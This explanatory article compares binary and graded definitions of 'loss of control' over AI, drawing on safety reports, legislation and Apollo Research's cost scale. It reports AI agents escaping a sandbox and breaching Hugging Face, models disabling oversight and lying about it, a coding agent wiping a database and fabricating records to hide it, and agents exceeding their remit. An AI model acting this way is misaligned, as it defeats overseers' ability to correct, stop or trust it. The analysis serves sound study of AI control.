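# What "loss of control" over advanced AI means: graded and binary definitions

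## What it takes to control an AI system

Researchers, AI companies and governments use "loss of control" for the danger that people will no longer be able to direct, correct or stop the AI systems they have built, but they have not agreed on a definition. Under a binary definition, people either have control or have lost it, and the loss is usually permanent or nearly so. Under a graded definition, people can lose some control, or lose it for a while, and then get it back. People often argue about loss of control in public without saying which definition they mean.

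A breach in July 2026 shows how much the meanings can differ. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing a large group of AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. OpenAI meant to keep them in a "sandbox", a test environment cut off from the internet. According to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*, the agents exploited a flaw in another vendor's software, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find secret information they could use in the test.

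The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, discussed the breach in The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. He said there was a reason that companies were saying "we're losing control". Yann LeCun, another winner of the award, was unworried by the breach. In Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

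Neither Bengio nor LeCun disputes that the agents escaped. Bengio treats the escape as people losing control, while LeCun treats it as bad engineering that a competent firm would have prevented. On LeCun's view, people seem to be as much in control as they were before. In February, before the breach, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) used a much stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, limiting "loss of control" to cases in which regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. They wrote that current systems had early signs of the relevant capabilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control". In July, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that loss of control, in their graded sense, was already possible and had been for a long time. They rightly complain that writers on the subject rarely explain what control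 is before they discuss losing it.

### The control loop

A control loop is a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. A thermostat, one of the simplest controllers, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the temperature someone has set, and switches the heating on or off. It then measures again, and the new reading reflects any effect the heating has had.

A truck driver runs the same loop with eyes, judgement and brakes, and the loop can fail at each point. Low sun can blind the driver, the driver can see an obstacle but be too tired to react, or the brakes can fail even though the driver reacts in time. Good eyesight and good brakes are also not enough if the driver does not know that ice lengthens the stopping distance. The cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby stated this requirement as a theorem in 1970: a good regulator needs a model of the thing it regulates.

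Suppose a software company leaves a group of AI agents to repair its code overnight. The company monitors them through logs, automatic tests and alarms. An engineer, or another program, decides whether the logs match what the company wanted. To intervene, the engineer can pause an agent, withdraw its passwords or restore an earlier version of the code. Each of these steps can fail. The logs may hold only the agents' own summaries of their work. The engineer may receive more alerts than anyone could read and start approving everything (psychologists call such over-reliance on a machine automation bias). Or the alarm may come after an agent has deleted the files. According to Chin and colleagues, Amazon's cloud business had a broadly similar problem in December 2025, when a coding agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote a whole software environment, causing an outage of more than 13 hours.

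Safety engineers use the loop to define when control is lost. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply a method from industries where accidents kill people. A controller keeps a system within certain limits, which they call safety constraints, and control is lost when the system leaves those limits. They stress that the whole system may become dangerous even if every AI component works exactly as its developers trained it to. This bears on LeCun's defence, because agents that do just what someone asked can still be out of control in the engineers' sense. The safety constraints apply to the whole system of agents, sandbox and staff.

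The loop comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. The concern about losing control of machines is roughly as old as the computer. Bengio and colleagues trace it to Wiener, to the computing pioneer Alan Turing and to the statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking.

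### Setting goals and getting them

Chin and colleagues define control as "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states. By this definition, nobody controls travel faster than light, which physics forbids, or the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does. An honest lottery winner has reached a goal but did not control the outcome, because it depended on luck. The words "plausibly" and "reliably" are deliberately loose because their requirements vary by case. An engineer might ask that equipment run 95% of the time, while a traveller just wants to arrive, barring something extraordinary.

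Most writers on the subject mean control *over AI*. Chin and colleagues mean people's control over their own ends, which may or may not require control over any particular machine. They give the example of a farmer who has a fine harvest but cannot cook, and so goes hungry. Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. A court that receives more AI-generated fake evidence than it can check has lost some control over its verdicts, though no AI system is running the court.

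The definition can be written as a function f(g, s) that returns yes or no, where g is a goal and s is a system for reaching it. A yes means a high chance of success, with no guarantee. Someone is in control of a particular goal g if they have a system s available for which f(g, s) = yes. To be in control in general, they must only ever choose pairs of goal and system for which the answer is yes. The test for any single goal is binary, but control is a matter of degree overall because everybody has many goals, some within reach and some not.

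Being in control takes four things. One is the ability to set goals and to change them when circumstances change. A tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport can save the holiday by taking another road or booking a later flight, but will lose it by refusing to change anything. A deadlocked parliament cannot even set a goal, because its members cannot agree on one.

Control also requires a working control loop, as described above, with enough power and range to cope with what happens. Under Ashby's 1956 law of requisite variety, a controller needs enough possible responses to meet the disturbances that its surroundings can produce. A heater that copes with a mild winter may be too weak for a blizzard. A powerful heater is no better if its thermostat takes a reading only once a year, or if someone has set it never to run at full power. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a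 system *can* do from what it *will* do, and what it will do has to match the disturbances.

Klarna, a payments company, is their example of an organisation that misjudged its variety. In 2024 it reported that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and resolving them in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for staff. The company shrank its workforce. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna went back to hiring people. The assistant had plenty of capacity for common questions but too little for rare ones. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner, has a similar worry about superintelligent AI. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports that he does not believe people can keep control of such systems by "just outthinking them so they can't escape". In Ashby's terms, the controller would have fewer moves than the system it is trying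 to control.

The last requirement is that when a system has parts with goals of their own, those goals must fit the goals of the whole. A delivery company that wants its parcels to arrive on time needs drivers who want the same while they are at work. It doesn't need to care whether a driver also wants to learn the guitar. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that contradicted the airline's policy. Chin and colleagues suggest this was presumably because the chatbot was optimising for appearing helpful.

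Some social theorists reject the idea of control altogether. Chin and colleagues discuss two, Watson and Brezovec, who hold that nobody can command a complex system such as a society from outside, only disturb it, and who recommend "attunement" instead. The reply is that attunement means watching how a system behaves and shaping the conditions around it, and that anyone who reliably gets results that way is in control. That seems right, but it also shows how broad the definition is. Chin and colleagues count a person missing a train and a government losing an election as losses of control. Their claim that the potential for loss of control already exists is best read in this broad sense, which doesn't indicate how bad the loss would be.

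### Whose control, and at what level

Chin and colleagues add that control always belongs to someone and always exists at some level. If a delivery company loses one truck on an icy road, the driver has lost control of the truck, but the company can send another and the parcels still arrive. If an earthquake stops most of the fleet, the company has lost control of its deliveries too. The company can succeed without controlling everything below it, since it sets the route and the deadline and leaves the steering to the driver.

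These qualifications settle some of the disagreement over the July breach. OpenAI lost control of where its agents went, and Hugging Face lost control of who could get into its systems. The United States lost nothing comparable, since its government could still make laws, collect taxes and hold elections. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent treated the breach as a matter for the firm, calling it the "responsibility of OpenAI management", as Forlini reports. LeCun's remarks about sandboxes are also about firms. Bengio's "we" refers to a wider group, and he was talking about where things are heading as well as about one test. A firm can have lost control in July without humanity having lost it, and humanity may still be on the way to losing it.

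But losses at one level can spread to higher levels. In late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for an estimated 88% of the language-model services that businesses bought for use in their own software. A fault at one of these companies could affect many firms on the same day and start to become a national problem.

### Four abilities

Discussions of controlling an AI system usually fail to distinguish four abilities, and people can lose any one of them while keeping others. Shutting down means stopping the system. Steering means getting it to do what its developers or users intend. Understanding means knowing what it does and why. Correcting means changing its behaviour after someone finds a fault.

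The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as Barrett and colleagues quote it, defines loss of control in terms of the human ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This covers three of the four abilities but omits understanding, which the other three depend on. Understanding is part of the loop's sensing and of the model of the world behind each decision. An engineer who cannot tell what an agent is doing will not know when to stop it or what to correct.

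### Control and alignment

Control is different from alignment, though people often use the two words interchangeably. A system is aligned if its behaviour fits what people want from it, and misaligned if it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Control concerns what people can do about a system, whether or not it is aligned.

A delivery company hardly needs to watch a driver who wants every parcel to arrive. If a driver would rather steal the load and sell it, the company needs locks, a tracker and someone to check the tracker. With those in place, the second driver may still deliver every parcel, and would then be misaligned but under control.

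Bengio and colleagues describe an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, threaten and hack them. Nobody had intended such messages, so the chatbot was misaligned. Loss of control in the report's strict sense would require much more. The system would need the capabilities to undermine oversight and a tendency to use them that way, and people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computers has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks. Researchers in a young field called AI control assume that a system may be misaligned and look for safeguards that would work anyway.

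Alignment does not guarantee control either. Chin and colleagues make it only one of their four requirements, and a heater with exactly the right setting still fails in a blizzard if it is too weak. They also point out that the rules that keep a subsystem aligned limit what it can do. An AI agent that must ask permission before every step is easy to keep in check, but it may no longer get its work done on time, and getting that work done was the goal the company running it wanted to control.

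## The view that control is lost when there is no way back

People who hold the binary view want to keep the phrase "loss of control" for cases where nobody can stop what an AI system is doing. Suppose a company leaves coding agents running overnight and they delete its files, but an engineer restores the files from a backup in the morning. The company's control loop still works, because somebody noticed the damage, decided what to do and did it. Now suppose the agents have also copied themselves onto machines that nobody can find, and every attempt to remove the copies fails. The engineer can see what is happening but can no longer stop it, so the binary view counts this case as loss of control.

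The best argument for this view is that people can apply the lessons of a failure only if they are still able to change things afterward. Engineers have made aircraft and power stations safer by studying accidents and changing the next design. People could do the same after a terrible accident if there was a way back, but not after an irreversible failure, even one that began quietly and killed nobody that day. On this view, using the same phrase for both would hide the difference that matters most.

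There is also a practical argument for a narrow definition. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts one because incidents that threaten catastrophe or extinction need different plans and more urgency than other incidents. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, worry that using the phrase for lesser failures would be "crying wolf", and that officials may come to dismiss the danger as remote and speculative. But they don't hold the binary view. They use a graded scale, with permanent, maximal harm, which they call strict loss, at the top.

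### The International AI Safety Report, phrase by phrase

The best-known definition of this kind comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 100 experts contributed. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which "one or more" general-purpose systems run "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible".

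A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, so a runaway trading program falls outside the definition, however much damage it does. The phrase "one or more" covers groups of agents that might be harmless individually.

"Outside of anyone's control" is a demanding condition. If one company, government or person can still direct or stop the system, people have not lost control of it in this sense.

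"Regaining" control is different from repairing the harm. If an AI system blacked out a city and its operator switched it off an hour later, people would have regained control easily, but they could not bring back the patients who died in the blackout. Conversely, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a forerunner of the series, says that an irreversible loss of control of some systems "is not necessarily catastrophic". For example, a self-copying program might be impossible to wipe out but do little except waste electricity.

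So the definition concerns whether people can regain control, not how much harm follows. Gruetzemacher reads it as covering only catastrophic or existential risks, which is narrower than its wording. But even Gruetzemacher does not equate "impossible" with extinction, and expects some cases to end in a lasting dystopia or the complete marginalisation of humanity.

### From "no clear path" to "extremely costly"

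The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) ended the definition differently: AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Whether a path is clear depends on what people know. Suppose a system spreads across the internet and for a week nobody knows how to stop it, until a researcher finds a simple fix. By the 2025 wording, people have lost control during that week because they have no clear path to regaining it, but by the 2026 wording they have not, because regaining control turns out to be easy, though nobody could have known that at the time.

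The change has the opposite effect when the way to regain control is clear but would do severe damage. Suppose engineers know they can stop the system by cutting off a continent's electricity for a month. Stix and colleagues noticed that the 2025 wording left unclear whether control is lost when recovery is extremely difficult and costly but still possible. Under the 2026 wording, it clearly is.

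Allowing that control might be regained at all is a large concession for a view that defines its loss by there being no way back, and Gruetzemacher bases an emergency plan on it. Where regaining control is extremely costly, the authorities would first contain the AI system by cutting off what it runs on, such as data centres, networks and power. They would then remove the threat before switching anything back on, since the system might have left dormant copies of itself on other devices, and only then rebuild. Where regaining control is impossible, there is no response to plan, so all the useful work has to be done beforehand. Some measures taken in advance could make recovery extremely costly instead of impossible. Gruetzemacher suggests, for instance, physical shutdown controls for energy infrastructure that only people can operate, and hardware that requires cryptographic authorisation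 before an autonomous system can act.

But better preparation could presumably also make recovery less than extremely costly, and the same AI system doing the same things would then no longer meet the definition. The definition also sets no threshold for "extremely". It is therefore binary but depends on the cost of recovery, which is a matter of degree. It can still be useful, just as courts can work with the term "serious injury", but its boundary is less clear than "no way back" suggests.

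### The Singapore and Shanghai wordings

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from a meeting of AI scientists, gives a similar definition. It covers advanced systems "such as AGI" that come to operate outside human control, with no clear way to regain it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

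The July 2026 edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), dropped "such as AGI", so a system need not match people's abilities to qualify. It kept "no clear path", which Bengio and colleagues had replaced five months earlier. It also counts cases in which people passively cede control, which Bengio and colleagues set aside in a footnote.

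The Shanghai statement of July 2025 came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West. Stix and colleagues quote its definition of loss of control, in which general-purpose systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "posing catastrophic and existential risks". The quoted words contain nothing about recovery, so a system that escaped for one afternoon and could have started a war would count as a loss of control even if somebody then switched it off.

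| Definition | Whose control | Way back | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | anyone's | no clear path | not a condition |
| *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, May 2025 | human | no clear path | not a condition |
| Shanghai statement, July 2025 | anyone's | not a condition | catastrophic and existential risks |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | anyone's | extremely costly or impossible | not a condition |
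| Casper and Mindermann, July 2026 | human | no clear path | not a condition |

Bengio chaired the report, sat on the steering committee for the 2026 Singapore agenda and, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), signed the Shanghai statement. So the differences in how the three documents define loss of control probably don't reflect a deep disagreement, but they still change which cases count.

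### Capability, propensity and deployment

Loss of control in this strict sense would require Bengio and colleagues' three conditions, on capability, propensity and deployment environment, to hold at the same time.

The capabilities include a system's ability to plan and act without help, deceive and persuade people, evade monitoring, and copy itself to other computers. Another is situational awareness, the ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. Researchers have seen simple versions of some of these capabilities in the laboratory. When told to reach a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and later made false statements about it.

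A system might have a harmful propensity because somebody designed or instructed it to undermine control. Researchers worry more about misalignment, which developers can cause by rewarding the wrong thing. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. A system can also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

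Companies can make the deployment environment safer by limiting an AI system's access and permissions, but this takes time and money, and competition may push them to do less of it.

The definition requires all three conditions, so a sceptic needs to reject only one. Some experts think AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities. Others expect monitoring to detect dangerous behaviour in time.

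In their February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible", that agents reliably failed on longer tasks, and that persistence, a system's ability to keep running when people try to shut it down, had appeared only in certain laboratory settings. The claim about autonomy no longer holds, and the one about persistence looks dated. By July, Casper and Mindermann could cite projects such as Conway and Moltbook, in which agents had earned money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. They reported credible fears among scientists that some AI systems could soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace".

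Bengio and colleagues also thought that current systems could not combine several capabilities over a long period in the real world. The July breach weakens that claim, since OpenAI's agents got from their sandbox into another company's systems in a single operation. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled cyber tests (Dong, 2026, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*). The tests caused no known harm.

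None of this amounts to loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it. Casper and Mindermann still judge current capabilities insufficient for loss of control, but they cite that same report for the judgement, so it predates the evidence they present alongside it.

### The argument that the first attempt must succeed

The best-known argument that depends on there being no way back comes from the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). "It" is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at any mental work. Their thesis, as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, is that everyone will die if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques".

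The argument about first attempts has five premises:

1. Someone builds an AI system that could defeat all of humanity if it acted to do so.
2. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system has the goals its makers intend.
3. Before that point, developers can learn only from weaker systems, whose failures people survive and can correct.
4. The powerful system differs from the weaker ones in ways that matter, above all because it really could win. Methods that worked on the weaker systems may therefore fail on it.
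5. If the methods do fail, the system kills everyone, and nobody is left to try again.

So the methods must work the first time anyone relies on them with such a system. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people rarely get something so difficult right on the first try, and conclude that everyone would die.

"First attempt" here means the first time developers are in a situation where they could not survive a failure. It may come after years of practice and thousands of small failures with earlier AI systems. Even if capabilities rise smoothly, developers must still apply lessons from failures they could survive to that situation.

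Having only one try can make success much less likely. Suppose a team has a 30% chance of getting a difficult machine right each time it tries. If it gets ten independent tries, its chance of succeeding at least once rises to about 97%, even if it learns nothing along the way.

MIRI supports the first premise in *The Problem*, a shorter statement of its case. *The Problem* starts from the claims that leading companies openly aim to build AI that can do anything a human can do, and that recent progress seems to have brought this within reach. The other premises are harder to establish. A reviewer in Lawfare writes that the book's thesis depends on three questions it does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

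That last question matters because frightening but survivable incidents might persuade governments to stop in time. But such incidents affect whether anyone builds a superintelligence, and the thesis is about what happens if someone does. This reply is sound, but if early incidents also teach developers methods that still work on much stronger systems, the fourth premise is doubtful. The main dispute is probably over how much of that knowledge carries over, and the argument about first attempts can't settle it. That argument makes a good case that the first attempt would have to succeed, but to show that it would fail, Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate case that alignment is very hard.

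Gruetzemacher's proposals challenge the fifth premise. They would base defences on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get round, so that people need not outsmart a superintelligent system. If that worked, some failures would be extremely costly but not final, and people could try again. Such failures would still count as loss of control under the 2026 definition, but the first-attempt argument applies only when regaining control is impossible.

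### Seeing the line, and who "anyone" is

A definition that depends on there being no way back is hard to apply, because nobody can tell that control is permanently lost until after it happens, and perhaps not even then. Regaining control is impossible only if every future attempt would fail, and people who had lost it would know only that they had not regained it so far. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, add that in the most severe scenarios people may be unable to detect an incident, trace its cause or recover from it. Researchers also can't responsibly run fully realistic tests of the most dangerous properties, which may limit how good the evidence can ever be.

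One reply is that people can estimate where a line is before they reach it. A pilot, for example, works out the point of no return from fuel, wind and distance. AI researchers can likewise measure capabilities, propensities and access. Gruetzemacher also suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be much easier to detect than milder ones.

AI researchers have nothing as good as a fuel gauge. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception and autonomous replication. They defined loss of control more broadly, as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system, but concentrated on systems that seek power and resist correction. They judged loss of control in that sense "weakly plausible", which rates the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in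 the real world, and the two on replication had conflicting results. The models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, well behind current systems. The reply therefore works in principle, but because the measurements are poor, developers would have reason to stop early, as a pilot with a poor gauge would have reason to turn back early.

The word "anyone" causes a different problem. Imagine that a general uses a perfectly obedient AI system to seize a country. Everyone else has lost control of their government, but Bengio and colleagues would not call this loss of control, because somebody still controls the AI. They have a reasonable defence, because they treat malicious use as a separate risk, and the remedies differ. People can bargain with the person who controls a system, or arrest them, only if there is such a person.

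That still leaves unclear how much control somebody must have. If one engineer can switch off one of the fifty data centres that a system runs on, is the system outside anyone's control? Uuk and colleagues avoid the question by specifying that they mean the developer's control.

Others define human control more broadly. A contributor to the *Forum* of Stanford University's DigiChina discusses a July 2026 essay in the Chinese Communist Party's top theory journal. Taken at face value, the essay suggests that the party is leaning towards a definition that includes preserving human judgement and power. Under such a definition, most people could lose control even while a few still gave the AI orders.

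Another complaint is that a binary definition is no use as a warning. Under this one, the 19 unauthorised actions in the British tests count as no loss of control, the same as a test in which nothing went wrong. An official who waited for loss of control in this sense before acting would be too late to reverse it.

Defenders can answer that other terms can serve that purpose. Doctors use "death" only for something permanent, and they still track a patient's condition with other measures, such as blood pressure. Casper and Mindermann treat "control-undermining" capabilities and behaviours as early warnings, and they want researchers to define clear red lines for when to act. This is a good answer if such lines exist, but so far they mostly don't. Bengio and colleagues write that it is still difficult to say when a model would be likely enough to undermine control that safeguards should become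 mandatory.

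## The view that control is lost by degrees

On the graded view, control over an AI system depends on how often it does what people want and how quickly they can step in when it doesn't. An office whose AI agent follows instructions 999 times in 1,000 has more control than one whose agent follows them 900 times in 1,000, and either office could gain or lose some control when the supplier updates the model. People who hold this view can accept that there may be a point of no return, but they treat it as the far end of a range and think people can lose a good deal of control well before reaching it.

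### Definitions that turn on reliability

Several official definitions allow for degrees. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, loss of control means that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. A company that can switch its model off at any time, but can direct it only most of the time, may already have a problem under this definition, depending on how often the model must follow directions to count as reliably directed.

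Read literally, the Code covers failures that have already happened. Stix and colleagues give three examples. AI systems have cheated on tests to get high scores. OpenAI's Operator agent bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask before taking irreversible steps. A coding agent wiped a company's live database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, add that the coding agent made up more than 4,000 user records to hide the damage and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data, which delayed the recovery.

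Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such cases. The Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a "significant impact on the Union market" and be able to spread at scale, and an unwanted purchase meets neither condition.

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents". These include loss of control, which the law does not define, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. A company that could no longer stop its model would not have to report a loss of control until the model hurt someone, although a separate category covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

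The widest definition is in a bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the same month. Under the bill, loss of control occurs if an AI system does any one of seven things: goes against its instructions or programming, breaks rules set by its designers or operators, changes its safety constraints without permission, exceeds its intended scope, pursues goals its designers or operators did not intend, gets round oversight or shutdown, or "otherwise" behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity". The word "otherwise" may mean that the senators had harmful behaviour in mind throughout. But as written, only the seventh condition mentions harm, and a chatbot that replies in English to a user who asked for French meets the first. Read literally, the definition makes loss-of-control scenarios certain, although the bill would have the Department of Energy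 evaluate how likely they are.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, written for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control for emergency planners. Their definition covers cases in which human oversight fails to "adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". Oversight can be more or less adequate, so this definition also allows for degrees, but the consequences it requires are too serious to include an unwanted purchase. Because they need only be "potentially" catastrophic, planners could count a near miss, such as an agent coming close to blacking out a region before an engineer happened to notice.

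The newest definition comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The panel, which Bengio co-chairs, uses the phrase much more broadly than the *International AI Safety Report* did seven months earlier. It calls worse cases "severe loss of control", and its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, does not estimate how likely they are or when they might happen.

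The panel's list of abilities also differs slightly from the Code's. It includes constraining a system instead of modifying it, and constraining would include keeping the system inside a sandbox.

Both lists are ambiguous. "Cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" could mean that people can do none of the three, or that there is at least one they cannot do. If people can't steer a system but can always switch it off, they have lost control only on the second reading. Ordinary English favours the first, since somebody who "cannot sing, dance or act" can do none of them. Yet Stix and colleagues give the Code's similar list the second reading when they count the deleted database, and on that reading the definition covers far more.

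| Definition | What has to fail | Harm required | Does it cover the deleted database? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, read literally | reliable direction, modification or shutdown | none | yes, if one failed ability is enough |
| EU Code, read as a systemic risk | the same | significant impact on the EU market | no |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | control, undefined | death or bodily injury | no |
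| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | any one of seven conditions | none for the first six | yes |
| Somani and colleagues | adequate constraint by human oversight | potentially catastrophic | no |
| UN panel | reliable direction, constraint or stopping | none | yes, if one failed ability is enough |

None of these definitions puts a number on "reliably" or "adequately". *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion piece on military AI, reports that agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the developers' cyber safeguards were off. Once staff detected unusual data transfers, they ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Staff could therefore stop the agents, but whether they could reliably direct them depends on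 whether 92% of runs without unsanctioned actions counts as reliable. That rate would be too low for an aircraft's autopilot, though perhaps not for a program that suggests restaurants.

### Apollo Research's scale

Definitions like these allow for degrees but give no way to measure them. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research tried to develop one by examining what researchers have in mind when they write about loss of control. They searched 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies for scenarios, which they defined as passages with a detailed story of how an AI system caused some outcome or a detailed argument for how one could.

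Most of the works never used the phrase "loss of control", so Stix and colleagues kept any scenario that fitted at least one of four definitions: those in the Code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* and the 2025 Singapore Consensus. This left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 had an outcome specific enough for them to estimate its cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the breakdown of critical infrastructure. The other four are a war, a hacking spree, an economic collapse and a case of mass manipulation.

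The scale has two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both keeping the AI system from doing more damage and halting the damage already under way. Stix and colleagues compare this to stopping a row of falling dominoes partway. Repairing the damage, like standing the fallen dominoes back up, is a separate task.

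The scale has three grades. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at high cost. Strict loss is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example.

In one of the bounded scenarios, the loss of control is nearly irreversible. American hospitals, banks and ports adopt an AI security system, which starts to treat human delay as a risk and locks out the administrators. When people take systems offline, the AI persists in firmware and backups, and recovery is slow but eventually succeeds.

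The line between deviation and bounded loss comes from a US government exercise. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies identified the kinds of incident that could threaten the whole country and set a minimum cost for each. The minimum was $100 million in direct losses for an earthquake, a flood or a cyberattack on physical infrastructure, and $1 billion for a cyberattack on data. Stix and colleagues adjusted the higher figure for inflation, to about $1.4 billion. They draw the line between bounded and strict loss at existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

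All 12 scenarios cost more than $1.4 billion. Eight are bounded and four are strict. Stix and colleagues infer from this that researchers don't use "loss of control" for smaller events, and they don't apply the term to deviations. So only two of the three grades on their scale count as loss of control.

### From dollars to points

To plot the scenarios, Stix and colleagues turned each cost into a score between 0 and 100:

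score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

The base-10 logarithm of a power of ten is its number of zeros, so it is 3 for 1,000 and 9 for a billion. For $1.4 billion, the threshold for bounded loss, it is 9.146. The bottom half of the formula is 14.740, the logarithm of $550 trillion, which is a little more than their estimate of the cost of human extinction. Dividing 9.146 by 14.740 gives 0.620, or a score of about 62. The score is 100 at $550 trillion, where the two halves of the formula are equal, and 0 at $1, where the logarithm is zero.

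Applying the formula to their estimates gives these scores:

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself and steals from banks | $3 billion | 64 |
| An AI email tool makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | 66 |
| AI systems cause months of blackouts in the US and EU | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| Military AI sets off a conflict between the US and China | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
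| An AI security system paralyses the United States | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| An AI system helps terrorists release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| People have to shut down an automated economy | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| An AI system releases a highly lethal virus | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

The estimates are rough, and Stix and colleagues state their assumptions. For the email tool, they assumed that one more American adult in every hundred would develop an anxiety disorder. That is 2.74 million people, each with about $2,305 a year in extra medical costs. For the blackouts, they assumed that 5% to 15% of electricity demand would go unmet for three months, and used published estimates of what each missing megawatt-hour costs the economy. This gave a range of about $0.8 trillion to $3.7 trillion, and they used the middle.

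Such rough estimates are less of a problem because the scale is logarithmic, so a cost ten times as high adds only about seven points. To estimate the cost of a paralysed United States, Stix and colleagues imagined Hurricanes Sandy and Maria each hitting the whole country as hard as they hit the places they actually struck. The results were $1.28 trillion for Sandy and $25.4 trillion for Maria. The second is about 20 times the first, but they are only nine points apart on the scale.

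The drawback is that the scale groups events that most people would want to separate. Bounded loss takes up a little over a third of the scale, from 62 to just under 100, but the costs at its two ends differ by a factor of about 390,000. A bank theft and a virus that kills a quarter of humanity both count as bounded loss. Stix and colleagues expect other researchers will need to divide this grade further.

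### Seven indicators and a colour-coded scale

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, grade the signs of danger instead of the harm. They define loss of control fairly strictly, as a situation in which an AI system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. They treat this as hypothetical, and their grades describe how close it may be.

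The method comes from military intelligence. During the Cold War, American analysts listed things an enemy might do before attacking, such as massing troops, and then watched for them. An item on such a list is called an indicator, and evidence that it is happening is called an indication.

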